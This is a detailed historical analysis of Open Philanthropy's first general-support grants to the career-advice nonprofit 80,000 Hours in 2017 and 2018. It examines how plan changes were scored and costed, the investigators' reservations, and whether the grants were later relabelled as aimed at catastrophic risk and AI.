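# Open Philanthropy's First General-Support Grants to 80,000 Hours, 2017 and 2018

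## The two grants, the funder and the recipient

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, awarded $1,125,000 to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good through their work. It awarded another $510,000 in February 2018. Both grants were for general support, so 80,000 Hours could spend the money on any of its work. The grantmaker was then called the Open Philanthropy Project and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

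Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours both had roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and take the most effective ways of doing good. The 2017 and 2018 grants were the first that Open Philanthropy made to 80,000 Hours. By 2025, Open Philanthropy's public database listed thirteen grants to 80,000 Hours, worth about $39 million in total. The first two made up about 4 percent of that total.

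Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, dates the award of the first grant to March 2017 in a record on its website, *80,000 Hours — General Support*. In May, Open Philanthropy (2017) published a write-up explaining the grant. The write-up includes forecasts about 80,000 Hours that date from 16 December 2016, so the investigation must have been well advanced by then. But in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Open Philanthropy's annual review, Karnofsky still wrote only that he hoped to recommend a grant to 80,000 Hours "soon". Formal approval therefore probably came early in 2017.

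Such gaps were normal. Karnofsky conceded in the same review that Open Philanthropy often took months to finalise and announce a grant after recommending it. In that time, staff had to agree terms with the recipient, complete due diligence, arrange payment and prepare the public page.

Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2018)* gives February 2018 as the award date for the renewal. Much of the decision had been made long before, because the 2017 write-up already contained a formula for the size of the next grant. Open Philanthropy's 2018 write-up is therefore short and consists largely of that formula and its result.

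### Open Philanthropy in 2017

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partners adopted the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Open Philanthropy was still separating from GiveWell when it made its first grant to 80,000 Hours, and it shared much of its operations staff with GiveWell.

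Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid for them. In the write-ups, "recommended" meant that a grant investigator, the staff member who examines a possible grant, had recommended it and that Cari Tuna and Holden Karnofsky had approved it, as Karnofsky explained in a footnote to the review of 2016. Karnofsky was a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and later its chief executive. Tuna was one of the two people whose fortune funded the grants. Approval was generally conditional on a grant agreement and due diligence. Neither write-up on 80,000 Hours names the approvers, but under this procedure the first grant needed the agreement of the investigator, Tuna and Karnofsky.

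Open Philanthropy had just become a large funder. It recommended over $100 million of grants in 2016, up from less than $20 million in 2015, while its staff barely grew. Its main causes were criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and the potential risks of advanced AI. Effective altruism was a smaller and newer area. In 2016 it recommended about $1 million for Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their wealth to charity, and $1.4 million for the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, two programmes that teach reasoning.

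In Open Philanthropy's plans for 2017, Karnofsky wrote that it now counted effective altruism among its focus areas, the causes in which it expected to keep making grants. The two organisations it still hoped to fund in this area were 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs conferences and supports local groups for the movement. Karnofsky expected that once Open Philanthropy had funded both, it would have covered most of the major opportunities in the area.

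Nick Beckstead, the investigator, gave a similar account in a talk that year, *EA Community Building* (Beckstead, 2017). He said the easy thing for a new funder in a field is to look for people whose work already fits its goals and to pay for projects that are ready to start. He described the first year or so of effective altruism grants in those terms.

The Centre for Effective Altruism received $2.5 million in the same month that 80,000 Hours received its $1,125,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017). That write-up was published in August, five months after the award. Karnofsky later reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that Open Philanthropy recommended about $7.5 million in effective altruism grants over 2017, and that about half went to these two organisations. This is consistent with the two grants' total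 of $3,625,000. The 80,000 Hours grant was about 15 percent of the year's effective altruism money and about 1 percent of everything Open Philanthropy recommended, excluding its separate grants to GiveWell's charities.

It is unusual to be able to reconstruct this much. *Giving in the Light of Reason*, a profile in Stanford Social Innovation Review, called Open Philanthropy arguably more transparent than any other big foundation. But the 2017 write-up gives only a case for the grant, several reservations and some numerical forecasts, not what Tuna or Karnofsky thought of them.

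### 80,000 Hours at the end of 2016

80,000 Hours takes its name from the rough number of hours in a working life. It began in 2011, when its founders were trying to decide what to do with their own careers and could not find good advice on questions such as whether to work on global or local poverty. By the end of 2016 it aimed its advice at talented graduates in their twenties. The annual review from 80,000 Hours (2016) describes three kinds of help:

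- An online career guide of more than 20,000 words, with supporting articles. The website had about 834,000 unique visitors between January and November 2016.
- Advice in person. Staff gave a workshop to over 2,000 people during the year and followed up one-on-one with the most engaged.
- Introductions to other people in the effective altruism community, who could help a reader act on a new plan.

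80,000 Hours had an average of about four full-time staff over 2016, led by chief executive Ben Todd, along with several freelancers. They spent a little under half of their time on online content and about a fifth on in-person advice.

80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) explains that 80,000 Hours was part of the same legal entity as the Centre for Effective Altruism, though it ran independently for most purposes. The review calls this fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a project operates under the legal status of an established charity. The Centre also handled most of 80,000 Hours' day-to-day operations, and 80,000 Hours contributed to the cost. The arrangement lasted, under successor bodies with new names, until 1 April 2025. Open Philanthropy therefore supported two parts of one legal entity with its two grants of March 2017, although it investigated the two separately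 and published a write-up on each.

Open Philanthropy's first grant was worth more than two years of 80,000 Hours' spending at its 2016 rate. The December 2017 review puts 2016 spending at $406,074 and income at $388,020, so the grant was about 2.8 times that year's spending. 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* (2025) lists 2016 spending as $0.47 million, which would lower the ratio to 2.4. The organisation kept much of its early accounts in pounds and is no longer confident which exchange rates it used before 2017.

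80,000 Hours did not intend to go on spending at the old rate. In its 2016 review it asked donors for at least £1.7 million, four times what it had raised in its previous round, and warned that it would miss the target without new donors. The sum was to cover:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Existing staff and freelancers in 2017 | £585,000 |
| Reserves to cover the baseline costs of 2018 | £670,000 |
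| Salary increases of about 30 percent, over two years | £350,000 |
| Two more entry-level staff, or one senior, over two years | £175,000 |
| A larger marketing budget | £165,000 |
| Less cash already in hand | −£250,000 |

According to the later review, 80,000 Hours reached its target of $2.1 million in March 2017, the month of Open Philanthropy's award. Half of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the five largest donors supplied 85 percent. 80,000 Hours called its funding base "top heavy" but thought it was strong because its donors could afford to give much more. The renewal was smaller, at $510,000, about two-thirds of the roughly $767,000 that 80,000 Hours expected to have spent by the end of 2017.

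Open Philanthropy's description of how the first grant would be spent closely follows the fundraising plan. The money would pay for new junior staff (four by this time), higher salaries and more marketing, with a substantial fraction held back for the second year. The grant was for general support and left most spending decisions to 80,000 Hours, but Open Philanthropy would release about $375,000 for second-year marketing only if the first year's results were favourable.

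### The grant investigators

Nick Beckstead was the sole grant investigator in 2017. He had a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University and had been a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's undated profile, *Nick Beckstead*. His thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, is about whether to prioritize people alive today or future generations, as 80,000 Hours noted when it interviewed him for its podcast.

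Beckstead was also responsible for the whole area of effective altruism. Karnofsky had picked him a year earlier to lead any grantmaking in it, citing his "strong connections and context in this community". A biography accompanying *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020* (2020) credits him with leading the programme's creation. In the 2017 talk, Beckstead described the job as keeping good relationships with people in the movement, understanding what was going well and badly there, and recommending grants that met its needs. He was therefore well placed to judge 80,000 Hours, whose work he had followed for several years, but he was not an outsider.

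Both write-ups carry a note that 80,000 Hours staff reviewed the page before publication, and that the investigators reviewed it but did not write it. This is why the 2017 text refers to "Nick" in the third person and reports what he is confident or unsure about. It is best read as Open Philanthropy's account of his judgement.

Beckstead investigated the renewal jointly with a colleague, Nicole Ross. The 2018 write-up attributes no separate task or opinion to either of them. A formula set the amount, so there may have been little work to divide.

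Beckstead was also a founding board member of the legal entity behind 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism in Britain, which later became Effective Ventures UK. He left the boards of Effective Ventures UK and its American counterpart on 23 August 2023 (Rose and lincolnq, 2023, *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*). The profile from the Centre for Effective Altruism lists him as a board member, and as chair of the American board, while he was working at Open Philanthropy. Because the profile is undated, it does not establish whether he held a board seat in March 2017 or February 2018, and the two write-ups on 80,000 Hours do not mention one.

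A few months after the renewal, Beckstead directed more money to 80,000 Hours through two Effective Altruism Funds that he managed. These funds pool donations and let a manager choose the recipients. In July 2018 he recommended $91,450 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $75,818 from what was then the Effective Altruism Community Fund, with a payout date of 15 August, according to EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018). The total of $167,268 came from the funds' donors, was separate from Open Philanthropy's grants and had a different purpose. Beckstead thought the recipients were much less short of money than they used to be, and suggested that they spend the grants on saving staff time, for example on better electronics or childcare. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's staff numbers. He referred donors to Open Philanthropy's published write-ups for his opinions of the organisations.

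## How Open Philanthropy judged the career advice in 2017

Open Philanthropy based its case for the first grant on 80,000 Hours' record of getting people to change their career plans. By the end of November 2016, 80,000 Hours had reported about 1,500 "impact-adjusted significant plan changes" since its founding, about 900 of them in 2016. The total is a sum of the weights 80,000 Hours gave to each plan change rather than a count of people, so its meaning depends on which changes staff counted and how they scored them.

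### Counting and weighting plan changes

80,000 Hours recorded a plan change when someone reported that it had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase the good they did over their lifetime. *New definition of a significant plan change* sets out the practical test, which dates from 2015. The person had to answer yes to a survey question about whether 80,000 Hours had caused a significant change, name the old and new paths, and identify what had prompted the switch, such as an article or a coaching session. Moving from academia to politics counted, and so did staying in the same career but giving away another 10 percent of income. Feeling surer of an existing plan did not count.

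An earlier definition had required a shift of at least 20 percent in a person's confidence in a path, along with a plausible story of how 80,000 Hours had caused it. Staff found such shifts hard to measure. The new test was easier to apply because it relied on people's own beliefs about what had caused the change and whether it was beneficial. 80,000 Hours left the harder questions to separate evaluations every year or two: whether the new plan was really better, and whether another group would have prompted it anyway.

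80,000 Hours collected most reports of plan changes through forms. Staff asked everyone they had taught or coached to fill in a feedback form. They also emailed a small fraction of users, kept a survey open on the website and sent it to all newsletter subscribers once a year. Each week they checked the new reports against the definition of a plan change and scored them, often after contacting the person for more detail. 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* attributes 30 percent of the points in 2016 to career-planning tools on the website and 29 percent to workshops and coaching.

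The scores, introduced in October 2015, were 0.1, 1 and 10. They were supposed to reflect how much more good a plan change would do than what would have happened otherwise. The typical cases below come from 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016). The counts come from the review that 80,000 Hours published a year after the investigation. By then, it had revised the total down slightly, to 1,455 points.

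| Score | Typical case | Plan changes to November 2016 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A move to build skills, with no clear focus on the most pressing problems | 890 | 89 |
| 1 | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge, or moving into policy or research on a pressing problem | 866 | 866 |
| 10 | Joining a highly effective organisation, or becoming a donor of over $100,000 a year | 50 | 500 |

Fifty people therefore supplied about a third of the points, and the 890 people with the lowest score supplied 6 percent.

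80,000 Hours meant one point to be worth about as much, on average, as one Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give 10 percent of lifetime income to effective charities. The pledge was a convenient unit because it already had an estimated value in money. *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?*, a review 80,000 Hours published in December 2016, cited Giving What We Can's estimate of £58,000 in extra donations per pledge. The estimate accounted for dropouts, money pledgers would have given anyway, and the delay before they gave it.

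But most people who scored 1 had not taken the pledge. In a random sample of 30 from 2016, seven had. Five were heading into policy, and others were taking corporate jobs, learning to program or starting doctorates. To give these moves a 1, staff had to judge that they were worth about as much as a lifetime of donations.

### The cost of a point

Open Philanthropy cited a historical average of about £472 per point. This is everything 80,000 Hours had spent since 2011, divided by all its points:

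£709,582 ÷ 1,504.8 = £472

For the first eleven months of 2016 alone, the result is much lower:

£228,080 ÷ 910.9 = £250

That one year accounted for 61 percent of all points but only 32 percent of all spending. The average through 2015 had been about £811.

Some of this improvement was probably real. 80,000 Hours had developed a four-hour workshop that produced about one point for every ten people who attended, at a cost of about £215 a point, excluding the value of staff time. But 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had surveyed users more often in 2016, so part of the growth came from recording a larger share of plan changes. The growth was also mainly in the middle category, plan changes that scored 1, which grew by about 360 percent, while those that scored 10 grew by about 50 percent. 80,000 Hours described this as a possibly worrying trend. It expected about a tenth of the 1s to become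 10s in time, because large career changes take years.

Beckstead did not accept the total as it stood, but he was fairly confident that at least half of the points were meaningful and valuable. If he was right, the meaningful points cost at most £944 each on average, twice £472, even if the rest were worth nothing. Open Philanthropy did not publish this figure, which only illustrates what his judgement implies.

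Among the plan changes he thought meaningful, Beckstead mostly agreed with the scores of 1, but he would have rated the 10s somewhat higher and the 0.1s somewhat lower. Raising the 10s would affect the total far more than lowering the 0.1s. Using the counts in the table, raising every 10 to a 12 would add 100 points, more than would be lost by scoring every 0.1 as zero. 80,000 Hours later adopted a stronger version of his view, deciding at the end of 2017 to add categories of 100 and 1000.

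Open Philanthropy's money would pay for future work, so the cost of additional points mattered more than the average cost of past ones. Beckstead was unsure how the two compared, though he thought the expected return was favourable. 80,000 Hours argued that £250 a point was about right and probably too high. Its staff guessed that earlier work would have brought in about 30 points a month during 2016 even if they had done nothing that year, and that if they stopped work at the end of 2016, they would still gain about 50 points a month for at least six months. Subtracting 330 points for the first effect and adding 300 for the second leaves about 881, or £259 each.

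However, 80,000 Hours thought a plan change was plausibly worth five times what it cost in 2016, and it wanted to increase spending until additional plan changes began to cost more. Future plan changes would therefore probably cost more than past ones, even if everything went well.

### How Beckstead checked the evidence

Open Philanthropy listed four main grounds for its conclusions:

- It had followed 80,000 Hours' work for several years.
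- It already knew the effective altruism community.
- It had spot-checked documents that 80,000 Hours supplied about plan changes.
- It had discussed with the chief executive how the advice was supposed to have an effect.

Two of the four relied on material or explanations from the applicant. The other two relied on familiarity, which could help Beckstead recognise an exaggerated story about someone he knew of but was less useful for judging hundreds of strangers who had filled in a form. Open Philanthropy did not report how many documents it had checked, and did not mention interviewing anyone who had changed plans.

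None of this could establish what people would have done without 80,000 Hours, because there was no comparison group of similar people who had not received the advice. The evidence that the advice caused changes came from people's own reports, sometimes made soon after a workshop and to the organisation that had run it. People also reported intentions, some of which they would not carry out. Other errors understated the effect, since some people whose plans had changed never filled in a survey.

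Even a thoughtful answer could be hard to score. Michael Page, a lawyer who had been giving most of his income to charity, left his firm for a senior job at the Centre for Effective Altruism after reading an 80,000 Hours article. He estimated that without 80,000 Hours there was a 75 percent chance he would still be in his old career, and a 50 percent chance he would be there in five years. 80,000 Hours concluded that it had mainly led him to move sooner. The value of the earlier move depends on how many years it gained and how much good his donations would have done in that time.

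Open Philanthropy later checked 80,000 Hours' claims more directly. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst there, contacted some of the people behind top plan changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked in more detail what would have happened otherwise. Some described a significantly smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. According to *Our mistakes*, a page where 80,000 Hours records its errors, Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the tracked plan changes by a factor of two. The estimate cannot simply be applied to the 2016 total, because it covers later cases. But it suggests that Beckstead was sensible to be willing to discount up to half of the points, and that interviews would have been worth doing in 2017.

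### The reservations

Open Philanthropy complained that some of 80,000 Hours' documents seemed "salesy" and gave an impression of more impact than it thought reasonable. This criticism applied to the evidence as well as the tone, since spot checks of documents were one of the four grounds for Open Philanthropy's judgment of the career advice.

It also objected that the documents did not cleanly separate the ways 80,000 Hours influenced people. The grant would expand particular activities, so it mattered which of them had worked. 80,000 Hours asked people what had been most significant in triggering their decision. In 2015, 42 percent named its online content, 20 percent a conversation with someone in its community and 16 percent one-on-one coaching. But many people had read the articles, attended an event and made friends in the movement, and their answers about the main trigger did not show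 how much each had contributed.

Open Philanthropy thought many of the most significant successes had come from networking that 80,000 Hours was unlikely to be able to scale up. Ben Garfinkel's case, one of the highest rated in the 2016 review, involved this kind of networking. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours met him at an event at Yale, talked with him over dinner, offered coaching and introduced him to a researcher at the Global Priorities Project, which then took him on as an intern. By December 2017, 80,000 Hours had acknowledged that research and networking it might not be able to repeat had caused some of its most valuable plan changes.

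Open Philanthropy's main reservation about the total was that 80,000 Hours had understated the part that other groups in the effective altruism community played, or would have played somewhat later in its absence. Open Philanthropy believed a significant portion of the points came from people who would have made similar changes at around the same time anyway. Garfinkel had already taken the Giving What We Can pledge and knew other people in the movement, though he thought there was a decent chance he would have drifted away.

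80,000 Hours' own statistics give this objection some support. Of 32 plan changes that scored 10 in 2015 and 2016, half were moves to effective altruism organisations, which had their own ways of finding staff. Among the 130 people who said how they had first heard of 80,000 Hours, weighted by their points, about 31 percent had done so through the effective altruism community, 30 percent by word of mouth and 21 percent through online outreach.

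### 80,000 Hours' defence of its costs

In the cost review, which Open Philanthropy listed among its sources, 80,000 Hours responded to the objection about the effective altruism community. It argued that it deserved some of the credit for whatever the community achieved, because it had helped to build it. It also argued that only 9 percent of the people who reported plan changes described themselves as heavily involved in effective altruism, so it was implausible that all of them would have changed course anyway.

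The second argument is sound, but Open Philanthropy had claimed only that a significant portion would have done so. The argument also counts people equally, although fifty people accounted for a third of the points. The first argument is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it does not show how many plan changes depended on 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours also made a stricter cost estimate than the £472 figure, counting the donations its staff could have made if they had taken better-paid jobs. At £18,000 for each of 28 person-years, these came to £504,000. Adding about £700,000 of spending gave £1.2 million, which 80,000 Hours rounded up to £1.5 million, or about £1,000 per point. Even this may have been too low, because a year later it valued an employee's time in 2016 at $86,000, more than three times the $25,000 it used for earlier years.

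It then compared the £1,000 with several possible benefits. The simplest was the pledge. 80,000 Hours had tracked 115 people who took the pledge in 2016 because of its work, excluding those who said they would soon have done so anyway. These 115 people made up 13 percent of the year's points, and 13 percent of £58,000 is £7,540 per point. By this estimate, donations from pledges alone were worth over seven times the full cost.

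A second estimate used the largest donors among people who had changed plans. 80,000 Hours approached 20 of them, and 15 replied. They had given £2.3 million since 2010 and attributed 29 percent of it, about £676,000, to 80,000 Hours. That was less than half of the £1.5 million cost. The estimate exceeded the cost only when 80,000 Hours added donations that the donors expected to make between 2017 and 2019, which raised the attributed total to £6.7 million, or 4.5 times the cost. Nine-tenths of that total had not yet been donated. 80,000 Hours also warned that these donations overlapped with the pledges.

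The rest of the defence consisted of case studies. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal welfare charities, had begun as an intern's project at 80,000 Hours and was directing about £1.6 million a year to the charities it recommended. 80,000 Hours granted that someone else would probably have started a similar group, but argued that getting it started just one year earlier would cover all of 80,000 Hours' costs to date. It admitted that each example was debatable and asked readers to consider them together, since only a few had to be genuine. It was 90 percent confident that donations to 80,000 Hours had so far done more good than donations to GiveWell's recommended charities.

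### Why the verdict was favourable

Open Philanthropy concluded that 80,000 Hours' efforts were "overall likely to be valuable and cost-effective". It did not publish a value for a point or a threshold that the grant had to meet, so the last step of its reasoning must be inferred. It probably reached this conclusion because the possible benefits were so much larger than the costs that they still outweighed them after heavy discounts.

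To test this with the pledge estimate, suppose that half of the pledges would have happened anyway and that everything else 80,000 Hours did was worthless. The benefit falls from £7,540 to £3,770 per point, still almost four times the full cost of £1,000. The £58,000 is the weak part of the calculation. A year later 80,000 Hours thought Giving What We Can's estimate might be a little high for new members, and also tried a value of $20,000, or about £16,000. With that value and half of the pledges still excluded, the benefit is about £1,030 per point, roughly equal to the cost. Any gain would then have to come from the other 87 percent of the points. Beckstead could doubt many of those and still expect the grant to do more good than it cost.

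## Whether the grants were made for AI and catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy's database now files both grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Global catastrophic risks are risks of worldwide harm, such as from an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled advanced AI. The documents from 2017 and 2018 only partly support the inference from this label that Open Philanthropy was funding a route into AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing such harm. Beckstead did hope that his grants in this area would bring people into work on AI. But Open Philanthropy gave a broader reason for these two, and few of the plan changes behind the first grant had led to work on AI.

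### The reasons given at the time

Open Philanthropy did not mention AI or catastrophic risk in either write-up. It described the 2017 grant as one of a small number for organisations that were expanding and supporting the effective altruism community, and the 2018 renewal as part of its interest in work related to effective altruism. The questions it planned to ask 80,000 Hours after the first grant were about hiring, fundraising, marketing, written material and the number of plan changes, not about which problems people had gone to work on.

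Open Philanthropy could also have classed the grants under AI. In the review of 2016, Karnofsky explained that it had classed its grants to two other organisations with close ties to the effective altruism community under the risks of advanced AI rather than effective altruism. It had granted about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and about $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI with human values. In the next paragraph, he named 80,000 Hours as a grant he still hoped to make in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy was open about its interest in AI, on which it had recommended about $11 million that year, so it had no obvious reason to disguise an AI grant as something else.

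Beckstead made the same distinction in his 2017 talk on community building. He put 80,000 Hours in the core set of community grants and separately listed grants that were more focused on AI and catastrophic risk, which went to the two institutes, the Future of Life Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson.

### What Beckstead hoped the grants would do

The talk is also the best evidence that the grants were made for AI. Beckstead said his highest priority for these grants was to find and recruit talent for the causes effective altruists favoured. He named global development, animal welfare, transformative technologies and global catastrophic risks, "especially AI". He expected the grants, if they succeeded, to do so mainly by bringing people into valuable work on those causes. But he was describing the whole portfolio, including the organisations on his AI list, and he did not say how much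 of this he expected from 80,000 Hours.

In its write-up, Open Philanthropy had explained the value of a plan change by comparing it to a pledge to donate, but in his talk Beckstead called additional funding for charities a secondary aim. He wanted more people in AI strategy, machine learning, biosecurity and government. For him, the pledge was probably a convenient way to measure value rather than the result he most wanted.

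Beckstead went into more detail in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for 80,000 Hours' podcast. Wiblin recorded it in September 2017, about six months after the first grant and five months before the second. Wiblin introduced Beckstead as his boss "in a sense", because Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the parent body of his grantee, 80,000 Hours.

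In the interview, Beckstead argued that almost all potential value lies in the distant future and the most obvious way to protect it is to reduce catastrophic risks. He ranked AI and pandemics highest because they seemed most likely to derail civilisation and received little attention from other philanthropists. When Wiblin asked where Open Philanthropy most struggled to find people who could do valuable work, Beckstead began with AI strategy, which includes working out a plan for very powerful AI that the main companies and states could accept. His main request to the effective altruism community was for more people to work on its problems full time, instead of only donating or treating them as a side project.

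Beckstead did not cite that request as his reason for recommending the grant to 80,000 Hours, although career advice is an obvious way to meet it. He also praised work on animal welfare and malaria. He did not think the community needed 2,000 people working on AI strategy.

Beckstead had for years connected the growth of effective altruism with the long-term future. As a graduate student, he helped Giving What We Can, which then focused on poverty, while writing a thesis about the far future. He told Wiblin that he had felt some tension between the two, but had hoped a larger effective altruism community would eventually help with existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential. He distinguished "targeted" work on particular risks from "broad" work that would help in many possible futures, and placed promoting effective altruism somewhere between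 them. On this view, he could fund the community for general reasons and still expect much of the benefit to come through AI.

Karnofsky, whose approval the first grant needed, wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that his views on AI risk and on the effective altruism community were "deeply intertwined". He had once been sceptical about both. By early 2015 he had decided that advanced AI with the wrong goals was a real risk, and he was surprised that much of the attention to it had come from effective altruists. He resolved to give more weight to arguments that the community took seriously. This would have been a reason to value the community as a source of ideas about many causes, and he did not discuss 80,000 Hours in the part on AI.

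Beckstead came closest to stating a mixed purpose in the summer after the renewal, when he made grants to 80,000 Hours from both of the Effective Altruism Funds he managed. These were separate from Open Philanthropy's grants. In the explanation published by EA Funds, he wrote that several recipients, including 80,000 Hours, could qualify for either fund because of their "dual focus on EA and longtermism". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

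### Where the plan changes led

AI featured prominently in 80,000 Hours' 2016 annual review, which Open Philanthropy listed among its sources for the first grant. 80,000 Hours wrote that in 2015 it had considered technical AI safety research one of the community's most pressing talent gaps. It published a career review of the path, which received over 8,000 views, and identified 46 people who had studied a relevant technical subject, were concerned about existential risks, wanted to enter the field, and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours. It also found a machine learning researcher to mentor them. One of the 46 had since taken a job at a leading AI company and another at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

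One of the review's case studies is about a Harvard student who had been fairly sure she would become a doctor. She read 80,000 Hours' articles on AI safety and received coaching at a conference in Boston in April 2016. By December she had a place on a machine learning programme at Cambridge, but did not yet know whether she would get funding.

80,000 Hours' priorities also affected its scores, because it gave more points to people focused on its top problem areas. It has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, according to its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). By relying on the scores, Open Philanthropy indirectly gave some weight to AI.

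But when 80,000 Hours sorted the plan changes that it had scored as 10 in 2015 and 2016, AI accounted for only one in eight:

| New path | Plan changes |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism organisation | 16 |
| Earning to give, with expected donations above $100,000 a year | 5 |
| Wealthy donor to top causes | 3 |
| Running an effective altruism student group | 3 |
| AI safety research | 2 |
| Building capacity for AI safety research | 1 |
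| Graduate study in machine learning | 1 |
| For-profit start-up serving the global poor | 1 |

AI is even less evident among plan changes with lower scores. 80,000 Hours did not use AI safety as a category in its random samples of plan changes scored 1 and 0.1. The closest match was two people who intended to do doctorates in economics or machine learning. Most of the 46 aspiring researchers probably had low scores because they had not yet entered the field.

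The table somewhat understates work on AI, because some people at effective altruism organisations worked on it. Ben Garfinkel was a visiting researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism and also belonged to a Yale research group on the global politics of AI. Wiblin had urged him to take the risks of AI seriously and to read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. Michael Page, the lawyer who joined the Centre, later became an adviser on AI policy at OpenAI. Even so, Open Philanthropy was looking at a record of more recruitment to the effective altruism movement than to AI safety.

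80,000 Hours changed its emphasis during 2017. In February, it decided to stop giving workshops and return to one-on-one coaching. It had found that it could attract strong candidates by adding an offer of help to its specialist pages. Its page on AI, with about 3,000 views a month, brought in one or two great candidates each month. Open Philanthropy had assessed the earlier, broader programme, and its write-up of the first grant still listed advertisements for university workshops among the planned uses of the money.

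By the end of the year, technical AI safety was 80,000 Hours' largest focus area. Over 15 people were pursuing it at graduate school because of 80,000 Hours. One had published a paper and three more were working on papers. Another five had turned towards AI policy or strategy, and two of them already worked in government. Nine people at effective altruism organisations made up the largest group outside AI among the year's plan changes scored as 10. Because so many people were now training for research, 80,000 Hours judged that only 40 percent of these plan changes were already having an impact, compared with 72 percent in 2016.

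AI was already 80,000 Hours' largest focus when Open Philanthropy renewed its support. Open Philanthropy still gave effective altruism as the reason and used the previous year's formula to set the amount, so there is no sign that the shift toward AI affected the renewal.

In its next annual review, 80,000 Hours (2018) reported that all of its plan changes scored as 100, and most of those scored as 10, concerned catastrophic risks or "meta" areas. Meta work supports other efforts to do good, for example by building the effective altruism movement or studying which problems matter most. By then, 80,000 Hours had recorded 20 plan changes scored as 100, eight of which it dated to 2016 or earlier. The 20 included a person's move from law towards AI policy and a doctor's move into reducing biological risks. Because a job at an effective altruism organisation could count as meta, these figures don't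 show that AI dominated its early results.

### How the label changed

Open Philanthropy's database applies the catastrophic-risk label to the first two grants to 80,000 Hours and to all eleven later ones. Good Ventures' records, which keep older wording, show that the label came later. They give the first grant's purpose as expanding and supporting the effective altruism community. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* (2019) gives the category as work aimed at "growing and empowering the EA community".

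Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* (2020) repeats the phrase about the EA community, while Open Philanthropy's page on the same grant refers to "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The rest of the text is almost identical, and both pages attribute the size of the grant to a committee for effective altruism support. Open Philanthropy most likely revised its page when it renamed the focus area, while Good Ventures kept the original wording. The pages also give different amounts, $2,893,125 from Good Ventures and $3,457,284 from Open Philanthropy, without explaining the difference.

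Open Philanthropy used at least one other name in between. In March 2022 Claire Zabel published *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022), whose title refers to both the effective altruism community and concern for the long-run future. Open Philanthropy described that year's general support grant with the same catastrophic-risk wording as on its 2020 page. The current label therefore reflects how Open Philanthropy later organised its work, and is poor evidence of why it made a grant in 2017.

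### The later grants and the turn to AI

Open Philanthropy's support grew greatly after the renewal. The eleven later grants in its database come to about $37.7 million, over a quarter of it for marketing:

| Year in grant title | General support | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.80 million | – |
| 2020 | $3.46 million | – |
| 2022 | $1.25 million | $3.00 million |
| 2023 | $11.03 million | $4.89 million |
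| 2024 | $6.60 million | – |
| 2025 | – | $2.70 million |

In the first two write-ups, Open Philanthropy described 80,000 Hours as helping talented young people who wanted to use their careers for social impact. From 2019, it described the organization's aim as solving "skill bottlenecks" in what the organization considered the world's most pressing problems.

The latest grant dates from February 2025. According to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* (2025), it was meant to expand the reach of the website, newsletter and career advice service, and was classified under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Unlike the 2017 grant's label, this one dates from the time of the award.

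A month later, on 20 March, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025). Niel Bowerman, who co-wrote the announcement, had been chief executive since January 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. Good Ventures did not mention AI in its record of the marketing grant, but the money would bring readers to an organisation that was about to focus on AI.

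80,000 Hours described the change as a shift in its effort more than in its opinions. Its advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in AI risk, while its podcast had covered many subjects. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and would probably publish no new articles on them for the foreseeable future. It would leave its old articles online and keep listing jobs unrelated to AI, but more selectively.

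80,000 Hours continued to focus on AI in 2026, with a less urgent forecast. In January, it changed its strategy page to refer to the possibility of AGI "within the next decade" instead of by 2030, explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before. Under the same strategy, it planned to do less to build the wider effective altruism community. Building that community was the purpose Open Philanthropy had given for its first grant.

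## What was expected, and what happened by early 2018

80,000 Hours carried out only part of the plan behind its first grant. In 2017 it hired more slowly than expected, spent little on marketing and ended the year with larger reserves than it had aimed for. It also changed how it scored plan changes, which makes two of Open Philanthropy's five forecasts hard to judge. The renewal was $510,000, well below the range Open Philanthropy had predicted.

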